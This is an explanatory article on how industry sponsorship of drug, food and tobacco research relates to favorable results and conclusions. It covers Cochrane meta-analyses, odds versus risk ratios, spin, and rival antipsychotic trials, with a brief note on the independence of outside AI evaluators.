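# Evidence that industry sponsorship biases published research, and how far it applies to AI evaluations

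## What sponsorship bias is and how it is measured

Company-funded studies favor the company's product more often than studies with other funding do. The pattern is clearest in drug trials, but researchers have also found it in work on tobacco and on the toxicity of chemicals. A sponsor is a company that sells the product under study and pays for the study, supplies its materials or runs it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a much-cited review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that compiles evidence on medical treatments, found that sponsored studies of drugs and devices had favorable results 1.27 times as often as others. Sponsorship bias is the part of this pattern that comes from distorted evidence rather than from the sponsor having a better product. Researchers dispute how large that part is.

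Concern about bias in industry-sponsored research predates attempts to measure it. *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2025), which disputes the idea of a distinct funding bias, traces the concern to 1917, when Torald Sollmann of the American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry complained of poor quality and secrecy in the reports the council received. In 1980 Elina Hemminki reviewed 566 applications to sell psychotropic drugs in Finland and Sweden. Most of the trials in them were uncontrolled, and many had never been published.

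To compare studies by funder, researchers also needed papers to state who had paid for the work. The *New England Journal of Medicine* adopted a policy on authors' conflicts of interest in 1984. *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (Krimsky, 2010) cites surveys in which the share of journals with disclosure rules rose from 16 percent to about 85 percent between 1997 and 2009. Social scientists had begun sorting drug studies by funder in the mid-1980s. The correlation they found became known as the funding effect (Krimsky, *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?*, 2012).

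The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous capabilities and unsafe behavior, and they often depend on the developer for access to the model or to internal information about it. An evaluator may take no money from the developer and still need its permission to do the work. Most of the quantitative evidence on sponsorship, however, comes from medicine.

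### Where a sponsor can act in a drug trial

Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), a University of Sydney press release about the Cochrane review, lists the points at which sponsors can influence a study, from framing the question to wording the conclusion. These points fall under four proposed mechanisms. Sponsors may choose questions whose answers are likely to help sales. They may design the trial to give their product an easier test. They may report selectively, publishing favorable results and omitting the rest. And authors may use spin, wording that makes a result look better than the data warrant.

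Suppose a company has a new pill for arthritis pain. It can test the pill against a placebo, the cheap drug that patients already take, or exercise, but it has little commercial reason to pay for the exercise trial. *Industry Sponsorship bias*, an entry in Catalog of Bias, an online reference work on research errors, lists as one mechanism of this bias choosing a question so that the answer is true but misleading. The company also decides which patients to enroll, and they may be younger or healthier than the people who will take the pill.

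The choice of comparator, meaning whatever the other group of patients receives, and its dose can also bias a trial. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024), in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, warn of trials that use a placebo where a proven treatment exists, or a weak active drug where a stronger one exists. In a head-to-head trial, which compares two active treatments, the dose of the competing drug matters as much as which drug is chosen. Too low a dose makes the drug look ineffective, and too high a dose makes it look hard to tolerate.

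The company must also name a primary outcome, the one measure used to judge whether the trial succeeded. For the arthritis pill this might be pain after twelve weeks, or it might be a surrogate, such as a laboratory reading, that is quicker to measure than the thing patients care about. A surrogate can miss fatal harm. Doctors once prescribed a group of heart drugs, the class 1C antiarrhythmics, to prevent cardiac arrest. According to Catalog of Bias, industry representatives and researchers working for industry persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept a surrogate outcome for these drugs, despite concerns that it would miss harm. A large randomized trial later found that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by about two and a half.

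Roig-Loscertales stresses that a regulator must authorize a drug trial and an ethics committee must review it before it begins. These checks constrain the design, but the sponsor can still choose the comparator and the outcomes. Roig-Loscertales accepts that the resulting information may not be what a prescribing doctor most needs.

Once the trial is running, the sponsor's money can improve how it is conducted. Sponsors typically hire contract research organizations, firms that run trials for a fee, and Lima and colleagues argue that these firms monitor individual hospitals far more closely than publicly funded trials can afford to. The analysis leaves more room for bias, because someone has to decide how to handle patients who dropped out, which readings to exclude and which subgroups to examine. Ioannidis (2018), in *Meta-research*, calculates that twenty yes-or-no choices allow 2²⁰, or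 1,048,576, different analyses of the same data. Trial registration is meant to limit this freedom by recording the trial and its primary outcome in a public register, ideally before the first patient enrolls.

Publication bias arises when studies with welcome results are published more often than others. Selective outcome reporting occurs within a single paper, when authors present the measures that came out well and omit or play down the others. Erick Turner's 2008 study of antidepressants, which Catalog of Bias summarizes, compared the FDA's files with what journals had published. Of 38 trials that the FDA judged positive, 37 were published. Of 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published with spin, and 3 were published as negative. Selective publication and changes to the analysis together made the average benefit look roughly 30 percent larger in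 the journals than in the FDA's data. The study had no independently funded group for comparison, so it cannot show whether academics with public grants would have left a smaller gap between the FDA's files and the journals.

The last step is wording the results. If the arthritis pill fails to beat the older drug, the authors can write that the two are "equally good", although a trial designed to show superiority does not establish that. They can also focus the abstract on a secondary measure that did improve. Lima and colleagues list both as forms of spin.

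### Results, conclusions and what counts as bias

Researchers count favorable results and favorable conclusions separately. A favorable result is a finding in the data that supports the sponsor's product, usually a statistically significant benefit. A favorable conclusion is the authors' written judgment in the product's favor, whether or not the data support it. Lisa Bero and colleagues examined trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. According to Catalog of Bias, 65 of the trials had a sponsor that made the newer drug, and of these, 66 percent had favorable results and 79 percent had favorable conclusions. At least eight trials, then, had a favorable conclusion without a favorable result. This need not be spin, since authors can reasonably prefer a drug that works as well as its rival and has milder side effects, so researchers have to read the papers to tell which conclusions are spin.

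The other distinction is between the funding effect and sponsorship bias. The funding effect is the observation that sponsored studies favor the sponsor more often than other studies do, whatever the cause. Sponsorship bias is one possible cause. Catalog of Bias treats the terms as synonyms, as does much of the literature, and this obscures the main disagreement in the field. Nearly everyone accepts that drug trials show a funding effect, but they disagree about how to explain it.

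### Counting favorable studies

Meta-researchers measure the effect. Ioannidis defines meta-research as the study of research itself, including its methods, reporting and incentives. Meta-researchers count studies the way a medical trial counts patients. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes a typical procedure, in which researchers collect the published trials for a class of drugs, divide them by declared funding source, and compare the outcomes. Researchers often present industry funding as if it were the treatment in a trial and the body of medical research were the patient.

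Suppose they find 100 independent studies and 100 sponsored ones, with these results (the numbers are invented for the arithmetic):

| | Favorable | Not favorable | Share favorable | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent studies | 67 | 33 | 67% | 67/33 = 2.03 |
| Sponsored studies | 85 | 15 | 85% | 85/15 = 5.67 |

The risk ratio divides the share of sponsored studies that are favorable by the share of other studies that are: 0.85 / 0.67 = 1.27. (In statistics, "risk" means the share with an outcome, whether good or bad.) The odds ratio divides the odds, which are the number of favorable studies for each one that is not favorable: 5.67 / 2.03 = 2.8. Both ratios describe the same 200 studies. Readers who take the odds ratio to mean that sponsored studies are favorable 2.8 times as often greatly overestimate the difference, which is 18 percentage points.

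*Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) explains why the odds ratio and the risk ratio diverge. The odds of an outcome are nearly equal to its share when the outcome is rare, but larger when it is common, as favorable results are in medicine. The risk ratio also has a ceiling when the outcome is common. If 66 percent of the comparison group has the outcome, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.5, because no group can go above 100 percent. A risk ratio of 1.27 therefore sounds smaller than it is. In the invented example, 33 of every hundred independent studies have unfavorable results, compared with 15 of every hundred sponsored studies, which is less than half the rate.

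The odds ratio can also be much larger than the risk ratio in real data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 percent) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80 percent). These counts give an odds ratio of 2.9 and a risk ratio of about 1.15.

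Higgins and colleagues note that published work quite often confuses odds ratios with risk ratios, and this has happened in the literature on sponsorship. In 1998, Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke. By the counts in Catalog of Bias, 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco-industry ties found no harm, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors. Those shares are 94 and 13 percent, a risk ratio of about 7, which is a very large difference. But the Catalog of Bias entry describes the industry-funded reviews as "almost 90 times more likely" to find no harm, which is close to the odds ratio of about 94 on the raw counts.

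Estimates of this kind come with a confidence interval, a range that reflects how far chance could have moved the number. According to BCcampus' *Fundamental Statistics*, a 95 percent interval means that if researchers repeated the study endlessly, 95 percent of the intervals they computed would contain the true value, provided the assumptions behind the calculation held. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value. For an odds ratio, readers check whether the interval includes 1, the value for no difference. Among the most-cited trials, the odds ratio of 2.9 for industry-only funding has an interval from 1.5 to 5.4, so chance alone is a poor explanation. Trials analyzed only by industry analysts also favored the sponsor more often, with an odds ratio of 1.8, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.9, so the data are compatible with no difference.

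A narrow confidence interval means only that chance error is small. If many of the studies in a pool are biased in the same direction, adding more of them makes the pooled estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### Why an association does not show its cause

Bero, the Cochrane review's senior author, called the review "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies. Roig-Loscertales replies that it establishes only an association. Nobody assigns funding to trials at random. Companies may fund drugs that are already likely to do well, and they run different kinds of trial. In a survey of three major medical journals, discussed by Lima and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues found that industry-funded trials more often used a placebo as the comparator and a surrogate as the primary outcome. A placebo is easier to beat than an effective drug, so some of the association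 could appear even if every trial were honest and accurate.

Whether that counts as bias depends on the definition. Roig-Loscertales uses Cochrane's, in which bias is a systematic error that would make repetitions of the same study give a wrong answer on average. A sound placebo trial is unbiased by this definition, because a public agency that repeated it would presumably get the same answer. But a doctor choosing between two drugs can still be misled if the literature shows only that each beats a placebo, or if the failed trials are missing from it. Cochrane's definition suits judgments about a single trial, but it leaves out distortions that exist only across a body of evidence, which are a large part of what critics of industry funding have in mind. The funding effect is itself a pattern across many studies, and Krimsky, in an interview for *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*,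 described it that way rather than as a verdict on any single study.

Roig-Loscertales argues that strictly proving bias would require researchers to identify the mechanism, rule out other explanations and show that the same drug, tested in the same way, does better when its maker pays for the trial. The ideal experiment would randomize the source of funding, but that is hardly feasible. The next best option is to repeat company trials with public money, and Roig-Loscertales gives one example. Novartis had won approval for ranibizumab, an injection for an eye disease that destroys central vision, based on two trials. The US National Eye Institute later paid for the whole of another trial, with more than 1,100 patients, including some who met the entry criteria of the Novartis trials. Patients who met the criteria of one Novartis trial gained 9.8 letters on an eye chart, compared with 7.2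 in that trial. Those who met the criteria of the other gained 10.8 letters, compared with 11.3.

The company's figures proved accurate. This is good evidence about ranibizumab but weak evidence about drug trials in general, because it concerns one product and regulators look unusually closely at trials that companies run to win approval. Some eye doctors were already using bevacizumab, a closely related cancer drug that cost about $50 an injection in 2007, compared with $1,950 for ranibizumab. The National Eye Institute paid for the public trial to find out whether the two drugs worked equally well. The Novartis trials had measured ranibizumab accurately but had not addressed that question.

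## Systematic reviews that count results favoring the sponsor

A paper that counts favorable studies by funder usually covers one drug, disease or set of journals. A systematic review of sponsorship collects such papers and combines their results. The reviewers work out a ratio within each paper, which compares sponsored arthritis trials, for example, only with other arthritis trials. They then average the ratios, giving more weight to papers that contain more information. Adding up all the trials instead could confuse the effect of sponsorship with that of the disease, because arthritis trials may succeed more often than cancer trials whoever pays for them.

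### The reviews of 2003

*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 30 papers that quantitatively compared drug-company research with other research, chosen after screening 3,351 titles and reading 103 articles in full. Fifteen of the papers supplied counts for a pooled estimate, giving 18 comparisons. Eleven covered clinical trials or meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier trials, and seven covered studies of whether a drug is worth its cost. In the pooled estimate, the odds of a result favoring the sponsor were 4.05 times as high in drug-company research as in other research (95 percent confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51).

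The table shows five of the eleven trial comparisons and the plain total for all eleven. Both ratios are calculated from the counts that Lexchin and colleagues list.

| Studies compared | Sponsored, favorable | Other, favorable | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized drug trials in five medical journals, 1992–1994 | 181 of 209 (87%) | 62 of 96 (65%) | 3.5 | 1.34 |
| Articles from symposiums and their parent journals | 39 of 40 (98%) | 89 of 112 (79%) | 10.1 | 1.23 |
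| Trials in five general medical journals, 1984 | 33 of 37 (89%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 5.2 | 1.45 |
| Randomized trials in five general medical journals, 1999–2000 | 30 of 44 (68%) | 15 of 28 (54%) | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| Multiple myeloma trials, 1996–1998 | 26 of 35 (74%) | 54 of 101 (53%) | 2.5 | 1.39 |
| All eleven comparisons, added together | 409 of 481 (85%) | 372 of 583 (64%) | 3.2 | 1.33 |

The symposium comparison has the largest odds ratio of the five and the smallest risk ratio. Its odds ratio is so large because only one of the 40 sponsored articles was unfavorable, and a second would have halved it.

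Lexchin and colleagues also examined whether sponsored research was of poorer quality. Thirteen of the papers they reviewed compared methods, and none found that it was. Of the nine that ran statistical tests, four found sponsored research to be better. But quality scores cover features such as randomization, blinding and dropout, and leave out the choice of comparator. In the paper on multiple myeloma, 60 percent of sponsored trials tested the new treatment against a placebo or no treatment, compared with 21 percent of publicly funded trials.

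The review's search method is a weakness. Searches of the two main medical databases found only 13 of the 30 papers, and the other 17 came from reference lists, outside experts and the authors' own files. Experts may remember a paper that reported a funding effect more readily than one that did not, which would inflate the pooled figure.

A few months earlier, Bekelman, Li and Gross (2003), in *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, had pooled eight articles covering 1,140 studies. Their odds ratio was 3.60, with an interval from 2.63 to 4.91. The two reviews agree closely but are not independent, because five of the eight articles are also among Lexchin's 30.

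### The Cochrane review of 2017

The Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues is much larger and covers medical devices as well as drugs. It includes 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. It pools results and conclusions separately, whereas the 2003 review combined them. The reviewers graded their certainty in each main estimate from high to very low.

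| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable efficacy results | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favorable conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favorable harms results | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

A moderate grade means that the true figure is probably close to the estimate, and a low grade means that it may be substantially different. The figure for efficacy results is therefore the best supported. The review describes harms results as similar regardless of who paid, but the interval is wide enough to allow a large difference in either direction. In six papers that compared studies' conclusions with their results, the two agreed less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83).

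Most of the drop from 4.05 to 1.27 comes from the switch from an odds ratio to a risk ratio. The trial counts behind the 2003 odds ratio, added together, give a risk ratio of 1.33. Conversely, if 64 percent of independent studies are favorable, as in those counts, Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27 for results corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4, and its 1.34 for conclusions to about 3.3. The remaining gap is modest and may come from chance, or from the 2003 review's mixing of results with conclusions and of trials with cost studies.

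The Cochrane reviewers then compared the quality of sponsored and other trials using standard items from Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, a checklist for rating each trial's risk as low, unclear or high. They found no difference in how the trials generated the random order of treatments, hid the next assignment from staff enrolling patients, or kept track of patients, or in how selectively they reported outcomes. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers unaware of who is receiving which treatment (risk ratio 1.25, interval 1.05 to 1.50). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard assessments cannot explain.

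### Should reviewers rate funding as a source of bias?

Bero inferred from this conclusion that the standard items were incomplete and that Cochrane should add funding source to the tool. In a press release about an earlier version of the review, carried by Medical Xpress (2012), Bero called for better ways to assess and handle industry bias in systematic reviews. The argument for a separate item is that funding shifts outcomes in a consistent direction even when the other items show no problems. Bero has also objected that the opposing view assumes reviewers can identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly.

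Jonathan Sterne, a statistician who had helped develop the tool, argued the other side at a Cochrane symposium. Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, called conflicts of interest a huge problem but saw little evidence that sponsored trials had worse methods or more fraud. He thought the problem was mainly the choice of comparator, unreported outcomes and unpublished trials. He argued that reviewers should look for these faults directly, often outside the individual trial. For the flu drug Tamiflu, he saw little sense in marking the published trials as biased when the bias was in the meta-analysis, which almost certainly omitted the negative studies.

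Sterne also discussed VIGOR, a Merck-funded trial comparing the company's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older drug, naproxen. The published paper reported five times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib but suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and rofecoxib stayed on the market for four more years. A label of "high risk of bias" could have done harm by giving readers a reason to discount data that were correct and alarming. Readers needed a better interpretation of the data and a fairer comparison drug.

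Rating funding as a flaw also has a practical drawback, because a rating that nearly every trial fails cannot help readers choose among them. *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review* rated 93 of 107 asthma trials at high risk of bias and none at low risk. The factor that most affected these ratings was possible inappropriate influence by the sponsor. The same trials had a median score of 4 out of 5 on an older quality scale, where 3 counts as good.

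Organizations that assess evidence treat study funding differently. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) reports that the Navigation Guide, a method for reviewing evidence on environmental health, rates funding as a source of bias. Two US government bodies, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the National Toxicology Program, recommended considering funding when judging selective reporting and publication bias. Cochrane was still considering the question. The agencies' approach is close to that of Sterne, who wanted every review to display conflicts of interest and to treat them as a reason to search harder for missing results.

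The finding that sponsored and independent trials score alike gives little support to either side. The tool does not rate the choice of comparator, so a sponsor can gain an advantage there without lowering the trial's score. According to Sterne, reviewers often mark selective reporting as "unclear" and disagree about it, so similar scores on that item are poor evidence that sponsors report as fully as others. But a difference in results that the scores don't explain is not necessarily bias, since better products would also produce one without changing the scores.

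### Do sponsored trials show larger benefits?

Cochrane's search for papers ended in 2015. The reviewers wanted to compare the size of treatment effects as well as the number of favorable results, but the 19 papers on effect size reported their data too differently to pool. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), a later review that Lundh co-wrote, made that comparison using eight studies that covered 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials.

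Their method compares company-funded trials with other trials in the same meta-analysis. Suppose a drug to prevent relapse has an odds ratio of 0.60 in company-funded trials, meaning lower odds of relapse than in the comparison group, and 0.75 in other trials. Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 gives 0.80. A result below 1 means the company-funded trials show the larger benefit. Because the trials in a meta-analysis address roughly the same question, this method removes some of the differences between products and comparators that affect a simple count.

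Nejstgaard and colleagues found no clear link between commercial funding and the size of the effect, with an overall ratio of 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06). They had planned in advance to separate studies that looked only at who paid from studies that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial. The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) for funding alone and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) for trials at high risk of influence by the funder, which exaggerated the benefit by 12 percent on average. This suggests that control over a trial matters more than who funds it. But the result depends on dividing eight studies into two groups, and Nejstgaard and colleagues call for confirmation.

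Sponsored trials can report favorable results more often without finding larger effects, because they tend to have more patients, and larger trials detect a given effect more reliably. Suppose a drug relieves pain in 50 percent of patients and a placebo in 40 percent. A trial with 100 patients in each group will find a statistically significant benefit about 30 percent of the time, and one with 500 in each group will do so almost 90 percent of the time. In *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, which covers 430 trials on wisdom-tooth extraction, the median sponsored trial had 199 patients, compared with 82 for all the trials together. Some of Cochrane's 1.27 may therefore come from sponsors paying for larger trials rather than from bias.

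### Food, tobacco and review articles

The gaps can be wider outside medicine. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favorable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturers paid for the work than when industry paid nothing. Among studies that gave people a drink and measured the effect, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry had an unfavorable outcome, compared with 7 of the 19 others. If funding made no difference, all seven unfavorable outcomes would fall among those 19 studies less than 1 percent of the time.

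Katan, who had worked with food companies, thought the study was careful but saw reasons the association might overstate bias. Five of the papers concerned outbreaks of food poisoning, and nobody would have asked a juice company to fund those. Companies also choose to study products they expect to look healthy.

Some of the most lopsided counts come from review articles, whose authors decide which studies to include and how to sum them up. In Barnes and Bero's count of reviews on second-hand smoke, the risk ratio for finding no harm was about 7. Mandrioli and colleagues examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favorable results, compared with 1 of the 23 without declared industry funding. The risk ratio is 17, but its interval is wide (2.3 to 127) because the comparison depends on so few reviews.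 Thirteen of the 23 disclosed no funder, and leaving them out reduces the ratio to 7.5 (1.07 to 52). The assessors also could not agree on what 12 of the 31 reviews had found.

The gap was narrower for conclusions, which were favorable in 4 of 4 industry-sponsored reviews and 15 of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. "Inconclusive" counted as favorable because it does not find against the product. Differences in quality, as usually assessed, did not explain the gaps, because 26 of the 31 reviews scored poorly.

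Competitors in the sugar and water industries funded four more of the reviews, and all four reached unfavorable conclusions. The number is small but informative, because industry-funded reviews reached opposite conclusions depending on what the funder sold. Greater experience or stricter procedures at companies could not produce that pattern. Sponsors could still produce it without altering anyone's work, by hiring reviewers whose opinions they already knew.

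The pattern was similar for authors' financial ties to food companies. Of the 22 reviews by authors with such ties, 18 had favorable conclusions, compared with 1 of the other 9. (The abstract gives the second figure as 4 of 9, but the paper's table and its risk ratio of 7.36 both fit 1 of 9.) In 13 of the 22, the authors had not disclosed the ties, and Mandrioli and colleagues found them by searching other papers, CVs and public databases. A count based only on disclosed ties would have misclassified those 13 reviews.

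Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, in *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, pooled nine studies that covered 983 systematic reviews of drugs and 15 of devices. Reviews that had industry funding, or whose authors had financial ties, reached favorable conclusions about twice as often as others (risk ratio 1.96, interval 1.23 to 3.13), but their statistical results were similar. This is probably because reviewers of the same drug mostly work from the same published trials, which limits how much their results can differ but leaves them free to describe those results differently.

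### Counts that found no difference

Some counts have found no funding effect. Science 2.0's *Lung Cancer Trials From Industry Aren't More Biased, But They Are Better* (2020) describes one by Pedro Aguiar and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Thoracic Oncology*. It covered 477 studies of non-small cell lung cancer from 2012 to 2017, 275 of them sponsored by industry. The sponsored studies did not favor the new treatment significantly more often than the others, and their risk of bias was similar. This is fairly strong evidence against an effect as large as Cochrane's for that disease, because a comparison of this size would detect one roughly four times in five, assuming that half of the independent studies were favorable and the gap was therefore about 13 percentage points.

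The sponsored lung cancer studies averaged 234 patients, compared with 103 for the others, which should have made favorable results more likely. Yet they did not have favorable results more often, which is some further evidence against a funding effect in this field. However, lung cancer may be unusual, and there could still be an average effect across medicine even if this field has none.

Other reports of "no difference" are much weaker. Lexchin and colleagues list one such paper, the count of randomized trials in five general journals from 1999 and 2000. The new product was favored in 68 percent of trials with only industry funding and 54 percent of those with only nonprofit funding. That gives a risk ratio of 1.27, the same as Cochrane's pooled figure. The difference was not statistically significant because the groups had only 44 and 28 trials. Another paper on their list found no link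 between industry management of a trial's data and significant results in HIV research. It included only 11 industry-managed trials, and the US National Institutes of Health monitored the research, so it is weak evidence about trials that companies run alone.

### Missing trials, missing funders and missing comparisons

A count of published studies cannot show whether sponsored trials succeed more often or whether sponsors leave more of their failures unpublished. Suppose sponsored and independent trials both succeed 64 times in 100, but companies leave 25 of their 36 failures unpublished. Journals would then contain 75 sponsored trials, of which 64, or 85 percent, are favorable. The combined trial counts from 2003 show the same percentages, 64 for independent trials and 85 for sponsored ones, so unpublished failures could in principle account for the whole gap.

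In one paper that Lexchin and colleagues reviewed, researchers at one center had published 65 percent of their company-funded studies and 90.5 percent of those funded by the National Institutes of Health. Many failed studies could be among the unpublished company-funded ones, but the paper found no sign that the two groups differed in their tendency to publish significant results.

Reviewers also need to know who paid for each trial. Of the 430 dental pain trials, 42 percent gave no details of sponsorship. Many counts put such trials in the "other" group, which they compare with the industry-funded trials. If companies paid for some of them, the two groups become more alike, and the count will usually understate the effect of funding.

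Some fields have too few independent trials for comparison. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena and colleagues found that 89 percent of the industry-funded trials favored the sponsor's product. They judged this from the conclusion of each abstract and counted a benefit in a subgroup as favorable, so the figure describes favorable conclusions more than favorable results. The share was 98 percent among nonrandomized trials and 86 percent among randomized trials.

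These figures are high, but Siena and colleagues did not count how often trials without industry money favored the treatment they tested. Doctors may also cite successful trials more than failed ones, which would raise the share of favorable results regardless of who funded the trials. Siena and colleagues write that their results do not necessarily prove bias.

Some products have no independent trials. *Efficacy, safety, and potential industry bias in using deoxycholic acid* reviews an injection that reduces fat under the chin. The reviewers found five randomized trials and rated two at low risk of bias and three as raising some concerns. They reported that all five had company funding, so they could not estimate a funding effect by comparing them with independent trials.

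## Head-to-head drug trials in which each sponsor's drug wins

Rival companies sometimes pay for separate trials of the same two drugs, so the effect of sponsorship can be studied without any independent trials. If sponsors had no influence, the two sets of trials should mostly agree on which drug is better. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, found that trials of newer schizophrenia drugs often disagreed, and usually favored whichever drug the funder made. In the conflicting pairs listed in the paper's table, one company found that drug A beat drug B, and the other found that B beat A. None of these pairs includes quetiapine, so the table does not show the circle described in the title, in which each of three drugs beats the next.

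Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch* recounts a dispute between Eli Lilly, the maker of olanzapine (Zyprexa), and Janssen, the maker of risperidone (Risperdal). In 1996 Lilly presented a 28-week trial in which olanzapine did better on some measures. Janssen criticized the trial the next day and then announced one of its own. The first eight weeks of Janssen's trial favored risperidone for hallucinations, delusions, anxiety and depression.

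Lilly's trial allowed 4 to 12 mg of risperidone a day, while Janssen's allowed 2 to 6 mg. Janssen objected to Lilly's doses because the average dose in the United States was then about 4.7 mg. Lilly replied that its range matched the drug's FDA-approved labeling and that the typical dose in its trial, 7.2 mg, was comparable to doses in several of the trials behind the drug's approval.

### Rating abstracts without knowing the sponsor

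Heres and colleagues searched a medical database for randomized trials that compared any two of eight second-generation antipsychotics, a class of drugs introduced in the 1990s. They added conference presentations and a few later reports, for a total of 42. Companies that made one of the drugs had fully or partly funded 32 of these, and 30 of those had abstracts.

The researchers replaced the drug names in each abstract with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and removed the doses. Two physicians who did not know the funder then scored each abstract from 1 to 6 according to which drug it favored. They agreed on the favored drug every time, and it was the sponsor's in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90 percent). The share was the same among peer-reviewed papers (19 of 21). Some of the 27 may have been near-ties, because the scale had no midpoint, and scores of 3 and 4 both meant that the drugs were about equal,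 with minor advantages for one of them.

Vedantam (2006) reports in the *Washington Post* article *Comparison of Schizophrenia Drugs Often Favors Firm Funding Study* that all five of Lilly's trials favored its drug, olanzapine, and three of Janssen's four favored its drug, risperidone. If the sponsor made no difference, a split this favorable to the sponsors would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. According to *Are drug studies fudged?*, a Gulf News reprint of the article, olanzapine also won both of Lilly's trials against Pfizer's ziprasidone (Geodon), while Pfizer's two trials were split.

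When the makers of two competing drugs each win their own trials against the other, that is strong evidence that something besides the quality of the drugs affects the published conclusions. The 90 percent figure alone could arise because companies pay for a head-to-head trial only when they have the better drug, but that cannot explain why both makers of the same pair win. More careful trials by companies cannot explain it either, because greater care should bring their results closer together.

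That influence does not require false data. Two drugs can have different strengths, and each company can choose the patients and measures that suit its own drug. California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* reports a similar defense from Lilly's medical director for neuroscience, who said that conflicting results do not negate each other and can help doctors understand each drug's strengths. Selective publication could also produce the pattern. If two drugs work equally well, each will win some trials by chance, and each company could publish only the trials its drug won.

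### Which sponsor was wrong?

*A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, by some of the same researchers, later pooled results from 78 blinded trials with 13,558 patients. Where possible, it used the same measure from each trial, the change in total score on a standard symptom scale, regardless of what the abstract had emphasized. Olanzapine beat risperidone by 1.9 points. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically, since drugs of this class beat a placebo by about 10 points on average.

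Sponsorship had no significant effect on these scores except in comparisons of clozapine with risperidone, and excluding company-sponsored trials did not change the results. In two trials funded by the maker of aripiprazole, olanzapine did better by 5 points. Much of the contradiction therefore seems to come from the abstracts rather than the scores. But the meta-analysis excluded unblinded trials, which the researchers had earlier found to favor the sponsor, and its test for sponsorship had little power to detect a modest effect.

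*Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a letter responding to Heres and colleagues, shows how abstracts can conflict even when the data mostly agree. In a trial sponsored by olanzapine's maker, olanzapine and risperidone did not differ on 21 of 25 efficacy measures, but the abstract emphasized olanzapine's advantage. In a trial by risperidone's maker, the drugs did not differ on 33 of 37 measures, including the primary outcomes, but the abstract emphasized risperidone's advantage.

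Lilly therefore seems to have been right that olanzapine reduces total symptoms more, but the difference is small. Olanzapine also causes more weight gain, so this does not settle which drug a patient should take.

### Design choices that can favor a sponsor

Two members of the Heres team read the full reports, looking for choices that could have helped the sponsor's drug.

Dose was the clearest source of bias in these trials. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses caused more movement problems without greater benefit, but several later trials still allowed up to 12 mg. Trials of olanzapine by its competitors often stopped at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. In patients whom other drugs had failed, clozapine doses often averaged less than 400 mg, although 600 mg or more had worked well for such patients. These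 lower doses of olanzapine and clozapine fell within the ranges in a US practice guideline, so following the guideline did not guarantee a fair comparison.

In the later meta-analysis, clozapine and risperidone did not differ significantly across all trials, but clozapine did better by 6.6 points in the two trials where its average dose was above 400 mg. This is weak evidence that dose matters, because it comes from two trials and a broader analysis found no significant effect of dose.

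The speed of dose increases can also affect a trial's result. Doctors must raise the dose of risperidone, clozapine and sertindole in steps, whereas olanzapine can be started at an effective dose. In a short trial, patients on a drug that needs a slow increase may spend little time at the full dose, but raising the dose faster can cause more side effects.

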